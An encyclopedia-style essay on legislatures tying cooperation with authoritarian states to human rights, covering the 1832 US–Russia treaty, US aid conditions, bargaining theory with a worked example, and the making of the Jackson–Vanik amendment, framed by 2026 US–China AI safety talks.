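# Tying cooperation with authoritarian states to human rights: legislatures from Jackson–Vanik to AI safety talks

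## What it means to tie cooperation to human rights

Human-rights linkage means making cooperation with a state on one matter depend on how that state treats the people under its rule. The cooperation can be trade, military aid, a treaty or joint scientific work. Governments practise linkage in private, but legislatures in democracies have given it its most durable form because they can write the condition into law, where it remains after the ministers who disliked it leave office. Many of the best-known cases come from the US Congress, including the 1974 Jackson–Vanik amendment, which tied trade with the Soviet Union to freedom of emigration. The question of whether to link cooperation to human rights has come up again in 2026 over talks between the United States and China on AI safety.

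Those talks aim at a narrow risk agreement, meaning one limited to reducing a danger both sides face, such as nuclear war or loss of control over AI. Linkage works differently here than in trade, where much of the loss from withholding a tariff cut falls on exporters abroad. If Congress withholds an agreement to prevent accidental war, it also gives up some of its own country's safety.

Under linkage, cooperation stops or never starts if the other government refuses to meet the human rights conditions. Two milder practices are easy to confuse with it. A government can raise human rights on a parallel track, at the same time as other talks but without making either depend on the other. Its negotiators might hand over a list of prisoners in the morning and argue about missile counts in the afternoon, and the missile talks continue whatever happens to the prisoners. Condemnation is weaker still,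 because a parliament that votes to deplore a crackdown states its view without attaching any consequence.

### Which deals a legislature votes on

A legislature can only hold back what it controls, and that depends on the legal form of the deal.

Congress has strong influence over trade because the US Constitution gives it power over tariffs. Normal trade relations is the ordinary tariff treatment the United States gives most countries. Until 1998 it was officially called most-favoured-nation status, which suggested special treatment. Many goods from countries without it face higher duties. Permanent normal trade relations is the same treatment without yearly renewal, and granting it to a country under Jackson–Vanik requires an act of Congress.

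A consent power is the right to approve or refuse an agreement before it takes effect. In the US, the Senate has this power over treaties and the House of Representatives does not. The President needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, so just over a third of them can block it.

Presidents often avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, which still binds the country internationally. Some of these agreements rest on a statute, which majorities in both houses pass before or after the agreement is made. Others rest on the President's own constitutional powers. Congress does not vote on these, or on non-binding statements such as a joint declaration of principles or a promise to keep talking. Two governments in a hurry to reduce a shared danger will be tempted to use the forms that need no vote in Congress. Congress can still refuse to fund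 what such a statement promises, or pass a law against it, but only after the fact.

Other democracies give their legislatures different powers over international agreements. The EU's trade agreements need the European Parliament's consent. The British Parliament can delay a treaty's ratification by objecting to it, but the government does not generally need a vote in favour.

### The instruments

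Legislatures have used five main instruments:

- Conditions on a benefit. The legislature offers something of value and withholds it from states that fail a test, as Jackson–Vanik did with ordinary tariffs.
- Refusal of consent. In 2021 the European Parliament froze its work on the EU's investment agreement with China after Beijing, in a dispute over Xinjiang, had put sanctions on some of its members.
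- Spending bars with certification. A certification is a formal statement by the executive that a legal condition has been met, which it must make before it may act. Under an amendment that the U.S. Congress passed in 1978, the United States may not give military training to a government with a record of gross abuses unless the President certifies in writing that extraordinary circumstances warrant it.
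- Sanctions on named people. The Magnitsky Act of 2012 provided for asset freezes and visa bans against Russians held responsible for abuses.
- Resolutions and reporting duties. The State Department writes a yearly report on human rights abroad because Congress requires one.

Sanctions on named people only loosely fit the definition of linkage, since cooperation with the state itself can continue unchanged. A resolution may do no more than condemn. A reporting requirement can have more force than it appears to, because a legislature can attach a consequence to a late report, as Congress has done.

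### The Russian treaty of 1832

Linkage is older than the Cold War. In 1832 the United States and Russia signed a commercial treaty that let the inhabitants of each country live and trade in the other with the same protection as natives, provided they obeyed local law. By the end of the century Russia was applying its anti-Jewish laws to American visitors. Roudik (2012) reports in *The Impact of Russian Laws on US-Russia Economic Relations* that Jewish Americans needed a special permit from the interior minister, had to stay in certain cities, and could not enter St Petersburg.

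The American Jewish Committee campaigned through 1911 for the United States to end the treaty, arguing publicly that Russia had no right to sort American passport holders by religion. Mazza (2021), in *Assimilation and Tradition*, cites the historian Naomi Cohen for a further aim, the emancipation of Jews in Russia itself. That aim makes the episode an ancestor of Jackson–Vanik, because it concerned Russia's treatment of its own subjects as well as of Americans. Woodrow Wilson, soon to be President, told a mass meeting in New York that America was not a mere body of traders.

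On 13 December 1911 the House passed a resolution by William Sulzer of New York declaring that Russia had violated the treaty and terminating it. An editorial comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, *The Passport Question Between the United States and Russia*, gives the vote as 301 to 1. A newspaper report, *Termination of Treaty Between U.S. and Russia*, gives it as 300 to 1, with Malby of New York dissenting.

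President Taft's officials did not want this resolution, and many of the arguments for it were shaky. As the journal comment pointed out, the United States excluded Chinese people of any nationality, including Russian subjects, and a state keeps its right to exclude foreigners unless it expressly gives that right up. According to historian Jeanette Tuve's *Changing Directions in Russian-American Economic Relations, 1912-1917*, the State Department privately thought Russia had kept to the treaty. But an election was coming, and Clifford Egan, another historian Mazza cites, argues that fear of losing Jewish votes largely explains what the administration did next.

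The Taft administration gave notice to end the US treaty with Russia before Congress had finished acting. The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the American Ambassador* (1911) contains a confidential letter of 6 December in which Secretary of State Knox told the Russian ambassador that the easiest way to avoid an embarrassing debate in Congress was to end the treaty and negotiate a new one. On 17 December, four days after the House vote, the American ambassador in St Petersburg delivered a courteous notice that the treaty would lapse on 1 January 1913. The Senate committee then replaced Sulzer's House resolution with a milder one that ratified the notice and dropped the charge that Russia had violated the treaty. The House agreed on 20 December, and Taft signed the resolution the next day.

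Taft and Wilson both tried to negotiate a new treaty and failed. According to State Department papers, the Russian foreign minister, Sazonov, had told the ambassador that Russia would not consider one unless it let each side exclude whole classes of people. In Tuve's account, he also called it "incomprehensible" that the Americans would risk a market that bought far more from them than it sold them, and added that no self-respecting nation would act under pressure from abroad.

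The termination seems to have changed nothing for Jewish travellers. A press report from St Petersburg, *America and Russia Reach New Agreement*, described an informal arrangement that left Russia's tariffs and its rules on admitting Americans unchanged. Tuve describes a hostile reaction inside Russia that included newspaper drawings of Uncle Sam with Jewish features, boycotts of American goods, and a failed bill to bar all Jewish Americans from the country.

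The damage to commerce was also small. There had been little trade to begin with, and it fell only slightly in 1913. The State Department had found only four visas denied on grounds of race or religion in the previous five years, though that count leaves out anyone who never applied. Congress lost the agreement and did not get the change it wanted. This is weak evidence about linkage in general, because it is one case and the two countries were already on poor terms.

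### The aid laws of the 1970s

Sixty years later Congress turned to something it controlled more directly, the money and weapons that the United States gave to friendly governments, many of them dictatorships. A new section 502B became law on 30 December 1974, four days before President Ford signed the trade act that contained Jackson–Vanik.

Section 502B of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-559* (1974) began as a nonbinding "sense of Congress" that the President should reduce or end security assistance to any government engaged in a "consistent pattern of gross violations" of human rights, except in extraordinary circumstances. If he continued the aid, he had to tell Congress what those circumstances were. Another nonbinding provision of the act said that none of its money should go to a nation that denies its citizens the right to emigrate. This was close to Jackson–Vanik's demand but had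 no enforcement mechanism.

The amendment notes in the U.S. Code (2010) show that Congress hardened section 502B in two steps. In June 1976 it turned the section from an opinion into declared policy, required a human-rights report on every country proposed for security assistance, and gave itself a way to demand an explanation about any of those countries. In September 1978 it turned the policy into a prohibition by replacing the words "It is further the policy of the United States that, except" with "Except". The ban remains in a 2025 official print of the U.S. Code's *Human rights and security assistance*.

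Economic aid had its own rule before either of those steps. The Harkin amendment, named after Representative Tom Harkin of Iowa, became law on 20 December 1975. It bars development aid to governments with the same kind of record unless the aid "will directly benefit the needy people" of the country, in the words of the U.S. Code's *Human rights and development assistance*. The exception addresses the objection that cutting off aid to a cruel government can hurt the people that government is already hurting.

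Both laws now define gross violations in nearly the same terms: torture and other cruel treatment, prolonged detention without charges, secret abduction, and other flagrant denials of life, liberty or personal security. This standard is much broader than a demand for free emigration and much harder to measure.

### The five parts of a condition

Conditions of this sort have the same five parts: the benefit withheld, the act demanded of the other government, someone to judge compliance, usually a waiver, and a way for the country to escape the condition altogether. A waiver lets the executive suspend the condition, in most cases after reporting its reasons to the legislature. The early cases handle these parts very differently.

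| | House resolution of 1911 | Section 502B today | Harkin amendment today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit withheld | The 1832 commercial treaty | Military aid and training, arms sales, arms export licences for foreign security forces | Development aid to the government |
| Act demanded | None spelled out; by implication, equal respect for all US passports | An end to the pattern of gross violations | The same |
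| Who judges | Congress, in the resolution itself | The President, with a right for Congress to demand a statement | The head of the aid agency, with a right for two committees to demand proof of who benefits |
| Waiver | None | Extraordinary circumstances | No general waiver, but an exception for aid that directly helps needy people |
| Way out | None, short of a new treaty | The pattern ends; for some kinds of aid, the President finds significant improvement | The pattern ends, or the President finds significant improvement |

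The finding of "significant improvement," which Congress added to section 502B in 1979, is oddly drafted because it releases mostly economic aid. It covers development aid and a few kinds of security assistance, such as peacekeeping funds, but not arms sales or military training. The President must describe the improvement to Congress before releasing the money.

The effect of a human rights condition depends largely on who judges whether a government has met it. Section 502B does not require the President to publish a list of offending governments or to reach a finding by any date. If he never concludes that an ally shows a consistent pattern of gross violations, the aid can continue without a waiver.

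Congress tried to guard against this with the procedure it created in 1976. Either house, or the foreign affairs committee of either, can ask for a statement on a particular country. The Secretary of State then has thirty days to set out that government's human rights record, what the United States has done about it, and whether extraordinary circumstances require the aid to continue. If the statement is late, deliveries must stop until it arrives, whereas under the main ban aid continues during a delay.

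Once Congress receives the statement, it can pass a joint resolution to end, restrict or continue the aid. The President can veto a joint resolution, so stopping aid against his will takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. The 1975 Harkin amendment instead provides for a concurrent resolution, which the President does not sign. That provision has looked weaker since 1983, when the Supreme Court rejected legislative vetoes of this general kind in *INS v. Chadha*.

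According to the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *How US Congress Can Use 502B* (2022), courts have declined to hear cases against the executive for breaking section 502B's ban. That leaves Congress to enforce the ban by passing another law.

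## When tying two issues together makes or breaks a deal

A legislature can set any condition it likes, but the foreign government can still refuse it. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have studied what happens when negotiators combine issues they could have settled separately. They call this issue linkage, and human-rights linkage is one form of it.

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, thought that most of the well-publicised proposals for linking issues in their day came from countries trying to use their strength on one issue to get their way on others. They noted that linkage can also benefit both sides, when each gives up something it values less for something it values more. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, pointed out that adding an issue can also shrink or eliminate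 the zone of possible agreement, the range of terms that both sides prefer to no deal.

Much depends on whether the added issue gives the other side another reason to sign or another demand to meet. The Obama administration tried both approaches when it wanted other countries to take prisoners from Guantánamo Bay. According to American diplomatic cables, it offered Kiribati incentives worth millions of dollars and told Slovenia to take a prisoner if it wanted a meeting with President Obama. The exchange with Slovenia never happened.

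It isn't always obvious whether a human-rights condition is an added demand or an offer. A law that makes ordinary tariffs depend on free emigration adds a demand if the country was going to get those tariffs anyway, but it is an offer if the country had no hope of getting them otherwise.

### A worked example

Suppose a democracy and an autocracy are negotiating a narrow risk agreement, such as safeguards against accidental war. The deal is worth 4 to the democracy and 3 to the autocracy, and no deal is worth 0 to each. Members of the democracy's legislature also want the autocracy to free a group of political prisoners, which would be worth 2 to the democracy. Freeing them would reduce the deal's value to the autocracy by c, because the prisoners might cause trouble and giving in would be embarrassing. Signing a deal without this concession would hurt the democracy's government politically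 at home, reducing the deal's value to that government by L. The numbers are only illustrative, and a 3 for one government need not mean the same as a 3 for the other.

When L = 1, the plain deal, without the prisoners, is worth 4 − 1 = 3 to the democracy and 3 to the autocracy, so both would sign it. Suppose the legislature then insists on the release. If c = 2, the autocracy still gains 3 − 2 = 1 from the linked deal, and the democracy gets 4 + 2 = 6 because the release also removes the political damage, L. If c = 5, the autocracy would get 3 − 5 = −2, so it refuses, and the democracy gets neither the release nor the safeguards.

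When L = 6, the plain deal is worth 4 − 6 = −2 to the democracy's government and fails at home whatever the autocracy does. Only a linked deal can pass, and only if c is below 3. In this case, the demand for the prisoners makes an agreement possible.

| Political cost L | Cost of concession c | Plain deal (democracy, autocracy) | Linked deal (democracy, autocracy) | Which deals beat no deal for both |
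|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3, 3 | 6, 1 | Both deals |
| 1 | 5 | 3, 3 | 6, −2 | Only the plain deal |
| 6 | 2 | −2, 3 | 6, 1 | Only the linked deal |
| 6 | 5 | −2, 3 | 6, −2 | Neither |

A benefit on a third issue can make a deal possible when c = 5. If the democracy adds a trade concession worth 4 to the autocracy, the autocracy gets 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 and can accept. The concession also has a downside for the democracy, perhaps lost tariff revenue or complaints from manufacturers. When L = 6, the democracy's alternative is no deal, so it should accept any downside smaller than 6. When L = 1, it could have had the plain deal, worth 3, so the concession makes sense only if the downside is smaller than 3.

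The trade benefit also separates the two uses of linkage that Tollison and Willett described. With L = 1 and c = 2, the demand alone lowers the autocracy's payoff from 3 to 1, which is leverage. If the democracy adds the trade benefit, the autocracy gets 3 + 4 − 2 = 5, more than the 3 it would get from the plain deal. If providing the benefit lowers the democracy's payoff by less than 3, both governments gain.

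The example optimistically assumes that the release reduces L to zero. Boram Lee, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, studied how governments use linkage to build support at home for trade deals. Advocacy groups tend to support linkage if they have ties abroad that help them press for enforcement, and to oppose it otherwise. If that pattern carries over to human rights, a promise that nobody can enforce will win over few of a deal's critics.

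### Bargaining at two tables

The political cost L comes from a second negotiation inside the democracy. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) describes international bargaining as a two-level game, in which a leader negotiates both with foreign counterparts and with the legislators, parties and interest groups at home whose support the deal needs. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win approval at home a "win-set". Two governments can only conclude a deal that is in both win-sets, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. At L = 6, the democracy's win-set contains the linked deal but not the plain one.

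Autocracies have win-sets too, since approval need not involve a vote. Putnam mentions the special say that Japan's military had over the London Naval Treaty in 1930. A dictator who wants to free prisoners may need his security services to agree, and their resistance is part of c. However, diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship find it harder to convince anyone that pressure at home limits what they can concede. This can also hurt the democracy, which may mistake a real c of 5 for a bluff and hold out for a release that never comes.

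Publicity tends to shrink win-sets, the ranges of agreements that could win approval at home. Putnam observed that turning an agreement into a political fight often draws in groups that are less worried about ending up with no deal. The group that cares most about an issue also tends to hold the most extreme position on it. If each group sets the negotiating position on its own issue, the other government will almost certainly reject the resulting package. For example, legislators who care about prisoners could write one clause and defence officials another, and even if each clause were defensible, the two together could require more than the other government will give.

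The timing of a condition also matters. A legislature that changes a finished agreement has in effect rejected it, unless the other side accepts the change. Putnam called it "involuntary defection" when a government breaks its word because it could not get approval at home. An autocracy that expects this will value the democracy's signature less and ask for more in return. Announcing the condition before talks begin avoids that particular problem, because both governments can take it into account as they negotiate.

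The size of c also depends on whether anyone inside the autocracy already wants the concession. Putnam's main case was the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth, and the United States to lift its controls on domestic oil prices. He concluded that the deal was possible only because a powerful minority within each government already favoured what the other governments were asking for. Chancellor Schmidt acted reluctant in public but let others push him into a policy he privately wanted.

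An autocracy might have officials who want to release prisoners and could use a foreign demand as their excuse. But Putnam expected messages from abroad to change minds more often between countries with close relations, and probably more often in economic talks than in military ones. Both points suggest that such demands are less likely to work on a rival during arms talks.

### Making the threat believable

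With L = 1 and c = 2, the autocracy gets 1 from the linked deal and 3 from the plain one, so it will free the prisoners only if it believes it cannot have the plain deal. If it refuses and waits, the democracy must choose between the plain deal, worth 3, and nothing, and would prefer the deal. The autocracy can foresee this, so it keeps the prisoners and gets 3. A public promise by the democracy's president never to sign without the release changes little, because he would have the same reasons to back down afterwards.

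If a binding law forbids the government to conclude the deal without the release, the plain deal is no longer available and the autocracy must choose between 1 and 0. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a passage that Putnam quotes, that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions and meet demands". One of his examples was an executive constrained by law. American negotiators have used their constitution in this way. During the Panama Canal talks, the Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty would have to satisfy at least sixty-seven senators.

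With L = 6 the democracy needs no law, because its government would prefer no deal to the plain deal. But this is hard to prove, since every negotiator has a reason to exaggerate opposition at home and governments are poor judges of each other's politics. The negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about the politics inside the other countries. A foreign government can check a statute much more easily than a claim about angry voters.

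Schelling also saw that a negotiator can become bound to a position that demands more than the other side is able to concede, so that the talks break down. The law that frees the prisoners when c = 2 prevents the safety deal when c = 5, and the legislature must vote without knowing which value is true. Let p be the probability that c is 2 rather than 5. With L = 1, the law gives the democracy 6 with probability p and otherwise nothing, while the plain deal gives it 3 for certain. The law is therefore worth passing only if 6p > 3, that is, if the legislature thinks its demand is more likely than not to succeed.

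A waiver would let the executive return to the plain deal if c turned out to be high. But the autocracy would know about the waiver, and if the executive is free to use it, the autocracy has a reason to hold out even when c is low.

Passing a law in public can also raise c. It might be 2 if a government frees prisoners quietly and 5 if it frees them under a foreign statute, because everyone can then see that it gave in. Sazonov gave a reason of this kind in the dispute over the 1832 treaty, and the Soviet government may have rejected a trade agreement in 1975 for a similar one. Asking for the prisoners' release in parallel talks avoids the public humiliation but lets the autocracy refuse and still keep the deal.

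### Why safety is costly to withhold

If the deal covered trade instead of safety, it might be worth 1 to the democracy and still 3 to the autocracy. With L = 1, the plain trade deal is worth 1 − 1 = 0 to the democracy's government, so the government loses nothing by refusing, and its threat to refuse is believable without much help from the law. A binding condition would be worth trying at almost any odds, because success brings 1 + 2 = 3 and the government loses nothing if the condition fails, compared with 3 in the safety case.

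The greater the danger, the higher the chance of success needed to justify a binding condition. If the safety deal is worth 40 to the democracy, the plain deal yields 39 and the linked deal 42. A binding condition is then worth imposing only if its chance of success is above 39/42, or about 93 percent. The same would be true of an AI agreement if the danger is as large as its supporters fear.

A greater danger can also make the autocracy more willing to concede, provided it sees the danger too. If the safety deal is worth 30 to the autocracy, a concession that reduces its gain by 5 still leaves it with 25. But a grave shared danger also works against linkage, because it gives the autocracy more reason to doubt that the democracy would walk away.

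But legislators may not feel the loss. The 4 or the 40 is the agreement's value to the whole country. That value is mostly accidents that never happen, and voters rarely reward anyone for those. They do notice when their government makes deals with jailers. According to Putnam, the win-set shrinks when constituents have less to lose from having no agreement, and the same presumably goes for losses they don't notice. A legislature may therefore find it easy to block a deal that the country badly needs. Foreign governments then have reason to take its threats seriously, which helps if c is low but is disastrous if c is high.

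### Evidence from European alliances

For a long time there was little systematic evidence on whether linkage helps governments reach agreement, because researchers need records of both successful and failed talks. Signed treaties are easy to collect, but failed talks leave no treaty behind. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, examined negotiations over military alliances in Europe from 1860 to 1945. He took signed alliances from an existing database and added failed talks he found in published diplomatic histories. He compared negotiations in which a government offered trade cooperation with similar negotiations in which none did.

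In his dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, Poast estimates that the linkage offers raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. That estimate may be too high, because historians could have left out some of the offers made in talks that failed. When Poast allowed for such gaps, the largest effect consistent with his data and assumptions was 23 points.

There are further reasons for caution. His wider collection of 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which 127 failed, included only twelve offers of trade and eight of aid. Before 1860, when free-trade agreements were not yet a normal part of European diplomacy, negotiations with trade offers were 51 percentage points less likely to end in agreement, although he warned against reading much into so few cases. Governments may also choose to make offers when they already think a deal is close. According to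 a roundtable at ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, his later book explained the success or failure of alliance talks by other factors, namely the compatibility of the parties' war plans and the alternatives open to them.

The main limitation of Poast's study for human-rights linkage is that it covers offers of a benefit, like the trade concession worth 4 in the worked example. Nothing in his data corresponds to c. His results give some support to pairing a rights demand with something the other government wants, but they do not suggest that the demand alone makes agreement more likely.

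Benefits may also help an agreement last. In his dissertation, Poast studied buffer states, which lie between two rivals that have recently fought. Those whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded less often than other buffer states, and their allies less often broke the terms opportunistically.

### Objections to putting a price on rights

Many people would object to the example because it puts a number on prisoners' freedom and lets governments trade it. Part of the objection is that the 2 measures only what the release is worth to the democracy, not to the prisoners. Someone who thinks the prisoners' gain should count could value the release at 8 instead. The linked deal would then be worth 12, and with L = 1 a binding law would make sense at any chance of success above 25 percent. The arithmetic can therefore include strong moral views if people are willing to put a number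 on them. It cannot help someone who believes that no government may ever bargain over torture, because that person would not assign a number.

It is also strange to reward a government for stopping what it had no right to do. This matters more to the people the government might arrest next than to its current prisoners, because a ruler who earns a trade benefit for each release has a reason to make sure there are always prisoners to release. Once rights are open to bargaining, an autocracy can also offer to cooperate on AI safety in return for silence about its prisons.

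A government that refuses to bargain over prisoners and signs the plain deal has still decided that their release was not worth the risk of losing the agreement. The worry that bargaining rewards arrests is more practical, and the choice of demand can reduce it. A ruler who frees everyone on a list can refill his prisons and trade the new prisoners for something else. A general right, such as letting anyone emigrate who wants to, is harder to trade twice, but he is also likely to give up more by granting it.

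## How the Jackson–Vanik amendment was made and the Soviet trade agreement lost

Freedom to emigrate is a general right of this kind. In August 1972 the Soviet government decreed that citizens with a higher education must repay the state for their schooling before they could leave. The charge, which became known as the diploma tax, could come to several years' pay. It hit Jews hardest, because they were among the few Soviet citizens with any real chance of an exit visa and many of them had degrees.

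President Nixon had visited Moscow in May 1972, and the two governments were working on a trade agreement as part of détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers. They finished it on 18 October 1972. The agreement had nine articles and three annexes, with several exchanges of letters (Starr 2017, *A New Legal Framework for Trade*). Each country would charge its ordinary tariffs on the other's goods. The Soviet government also agreed to pay off debts from wartime lend-lease aid, but it made most of the payments depend on getting these lower tariffs.

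Nixon could sign the agreement, but he needed Congress to lower the tariffs. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State who distrusted the Soviet Union and hoped to be president, had already seen an opportunity in this. On 4 October he introduced an amendment to deny ordinary tariff rates and government credits to Communist countries that restricted emigration. About three-quarters of the Senate co-sponsored it. Charles Vanik of Ohio took the proposal to the House, where he gathered 289 co-sponsors, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *An Historic Understanding Is Reached on Soviet Emigration Practices*.

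The Soviet authorities stopped collecting the diploma tax in 1973 but did not repeal the decree. This was the clearest concession of the episode, and they made it before the amendment became law. Nixon's officials had also complained about the tax in private, so both they and Jackson could claim credit. Jackson kept pushing for the amendment because the Soviet government could still refuse to issue exit visas, even if it no longer charged for them. In December 1973 the House added the full amendment to a large trade bill.

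### Two letters and a denial

The House version had no waiver. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger wanted one. After Nixon resigned in August 1974, the Ford administration reached a compromise with Jackson. He would add a waiver to his amendment, and in return Kissinger would obtain Soviet commitments on emigration.

Jackson never discussed the terms with the Soviet government. "We purposely avoided negotiating with the Russians," he said in JTA's *First Effects on USSR Emigration Not Expected to Be Felt*. Kissinger carried messages between them, so each knew the other's position mainly through him.

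The bargain took the form of two letters dated 18 October 1974, which Jackson gave to the press that day. In the first (Office of Senator Henry M. Jackson, *Letters of Agreement on Trade and Emigration Amendment for Signature*, 1974), Kissinger wrote that "we have been assured" of new Soviet practices. Officials would not let employers fire or demote people for applying to leave. They would stop obstructing applications, handle them in order and without discrimination, and treat hardship cases sympathetically. The diploma tax would stay suspended. Kissinger also stated an "assumption" that emigration would rise from its 1973 level until it matched the number of applicants, but he gave no figure.

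Jackson's reply was much more specific. He understood the ban on reprisals to cover drafting applicants into the army and bringing criminal charges against them. Adults would no longer need their parents' permission, and people who had handled secrets should be able to leave within three years. He set 60,000 visas a year as "a minimum standard of initial compliance" and wrote that he understood the President would use the same figure. Kissinger's letter promised only that Jackson's understandings would be "among the considerations" the President applied.

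The White House backed away from Jackson's figure of 60,000 within three days. Ford's press secretary said that Kissinger's letter contained all the assurances the United States had received, according to a statement reproduced in a note to Sonnenfeldt (1974), in *Message From the Counselor of the Department of State*. Jackson promptly repeated the figure, according to JTA's *Ford Stresses That the USSR Has Not Pledged to Allow a Specific*.

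The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, went much further in a letter he gave Kissinger in Moscow on 26 October. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974) includes the full text. Gromyko wrote that emigration was a matter for the Soviet state alone and that his government had only described the existing situation. He rejected the attempt to turn its explanations into "some kind of assurances". Soviet officials, he said, had mentioned numbers only to show that fewer people now wanted to leave.

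The bargain had therefore grown at each stage. Gromyko called it information, Kissinger wrote of assurances in his letter, and Jackson wrote of a minimum of 60,000 visas in his. Some of this vagueness was useful because it let three parties who disagreed accept the same deal. But the deal could survive only if nobody asked the Soviet government to confirm it in public.

Kissinger told Ford that Gromyko's letter could mean one of two things. The Soviet government might be standing by the understanding but planning to present it as existing practice, or it might be preparing to change nothing. He advised going ahead. At worst, he wrote, the Soviet Union would get ordinary tariffs for eighteen months without giving anything in return, and he expected it to "perform quite well for fear of strengthening Jackson".

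When Kissinger testified to the Senate Finance Committee on 3 December, he didn't show the senators the letter in which Gromyko had already rejected the central claim of the October letters. According to JTA's *Kissinger Appeals to Congress to Keep J/M-V Legislation Intact*, he called the compromise satisfactory and asked members not to endanger it with their questions. He did warn them that the Soviet government would repudiate any claim that it had given formal assurances.

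### The credit limit and the votes

The Soviet leaders wanted American loans as well as ordinary tariffs, and perhaps wanted the loans more. The Soviet Union had few manufactured goods that Americans would buy, but it badly needed money and equipment to develop its gas and oil. The Export-Import Bank, a US government agency that finances American exports, could lend for this at favourable rates. JTA's *Soviet Government Cancels Trade Agreement with the U.S* (1975) reports that the Soviets hoped for some $8 billion in American money for the Siberian fields.

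Senator Adlai Stevenson III of Illinois amended a separate bill renewing the bank's authority to cap new lending to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years, with tighter restrictions on energy projects. The President could not raise the cap without the approval of Congress. Unlike Jackson's amendment, Stevenson's was not tied to emigration, so the cap would apply however many people the Soviet government allowed to leave.

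On 18 December 1974 the Soviet news agency Tass published Gromyko's letter. JTA's *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration* reported speculation that Moscow published it to please Egypt before a visit by the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. According to *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (1974), the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Kissinger over breakfast that same morning that the aim was to make the Soviet position clear while Congress was debating both bills.

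Dobrynin complained at length about the credit limit, which worked out at $75 million a year, "next to nothing" for trade between two such large countries. Since 1972 the Soviet Union had been able to borrow without a special ceiling, so in this respect the new law would leave it worse off than before détente in trade began. Kissinger claimed not to have known how bad the bank bill was, though Dobrynin was sceptical. Kissinger telephoned his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, shouted at him for not passing on the news, and then told Ford that they had concentrated on Jackson's bill and neglected the other one.

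They discussed a veto, but Ford eventually signed both bills. Meanwhile, congressional leaders had ignored Gromyko's denial and hurried to finish the trade bill, according to JTA's *State Department Says Kissinger Stands by His Letter to Jackson*. The recorded votes were as follows.

| Date | Chamber | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 1973 | House | Vanik's amendment | 319 | 80 |
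| 11 December 1973 | House | The trade bill | 272 | 140 |
| 13 December 1974 | Senate | Jackson's amendment, with the waiver | 88 | 0 |
| 13 December 1974 | Senate | The trade bill | 77 | 4 |
| 20 December 1974 | Senate | Final version of the bill | 72 | 4 |
| 20 December 1974 | House | Final version of the bill | 323 | 36 |

The Senate approved Jackson's amendment unanimously, which may be why some encyclopedia pages wrongly claim that the whole Trade Act passed unanimously. The final bill passed by large majorities, but these do not measure support for linkage, because the bill also covered tariff talks, help for industries hurt by imports, and preferences for developing countries.

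### Section 402, clause by clause

Ford signed the Trade Act on 3 January 1975. Its emigration condition, section 402, is section 2432 of the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties*.

The amendment applies to countries with a "nonmarket economy", which in practice meant Communist ones, and does not name the Soviet Union. Countries that already had ordinary tariff treatment when the act became law, such as Poland and Yugoslavia, were exempt.

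Subsection (a) disqualifies a country for any of three practices: denying its citizens the right or opportunity to emigrate, charging more than a nominal tax on emigration or the necessary documents, or imposing more than a nominal charge of any sort on people because they want to leave. The last two clauses are aimed at the diploma tax and any replacement under another name. The subsection covers every citizen, although the politics of the bill had centred on Jews.

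A country that fails loses three benefits:

- normal trade relations;
- American government credits, credit guarantees and investment guarantees, whether direct or indirect;
- the possibility of a commercial agreement with the President.

Under subsection (a) alone, the penalty begins only when the President determines that a country is in violation, the same loophole as in section 502B, the rule on military aid. Subsection (b) closes this loophole by denying a country the benefits until the President reports to Congress that the country is not in violation. He must update the report every June and December.

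Subsection (c) contains the waiver that Kissinger had bargained for. The President can suspend the condition for a country by executive order if he reports to Congress that the waiver will "substantially promote the objectives of this section", meaning freer emigration. He must also report that he "has received assurances" that the country's practices will lead substantially towards those objectives. He can't waive the condition simply because trade or good relations would benefit the United States.

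The waiver power initially lasted eighteen months, after which Congress had several chances to end it. Under subsection (d), printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Emigration Amendment to the Trade Reform Act of 1974* (1974), the President had to ask for an extension at least thirty days before the power expired and give reasons for each country that had a waiver. The two houses could approve the extension by concurrent resolution and leave out any country they chose. If they reached no decision, the power continued for sixty days while they tried again. If they still had not decided, it ran for the rest of the year unless either house voted to disapprove within the next forty-five days.

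Later extensions were simpler. Each lasted a year unless either house passed a resolution, within sixty days of the previous extension's end, against the waiver power as a whole or against its use for one country. A majority in a single chamber could end a country's lower tariffs, and the President could not veto the decision. In 1990, after the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress required a joint resolution instead, which a President can veto.

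A Soviet planner would have seen a benefit that could vanish after eighteen months, and then every year, if either American chamber lost patience.

### The refusal

Ford promised to carry out the act but criticised language that he said other sovereign nations could only see as "objectionable and discriminatory". A State Department bulletin held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library (1975) contains his signing remarks and a transcript of the news conference at which Kissinger announced that the Soviet trade agreement would not take effect.

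The 1972 agreement could not enter into force until the two governments exchanged written notices. American officials now told the Soviet government that the notices must allow the three-year agreement to lapse after eighteen months. Ford would also have to report to Congress that he had received assurances on emigration, which Gromyko had already denied giving.

In an answer received on 10 January, the Soviet government refused to accept a trading relationship based on the new legislation. It said that the 1972 agreement provided for the unconditional removal of discriminatory restrictions and that the law interfered in Soviet domestic affairs. It also said it would repudiate any American claim to have received assurances. Kissinger made the answer public on the 14th, saying that the agreement could not take effect and that Ford had no plans to use the waiver.

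The refusal also cost the United States money. A reporter pointed out that the Soviet Union had to make further lend-lease payments only if it received the lower tariffs, and Kissinger thought this was a reasonable reading.

### The demand or the credit limit?

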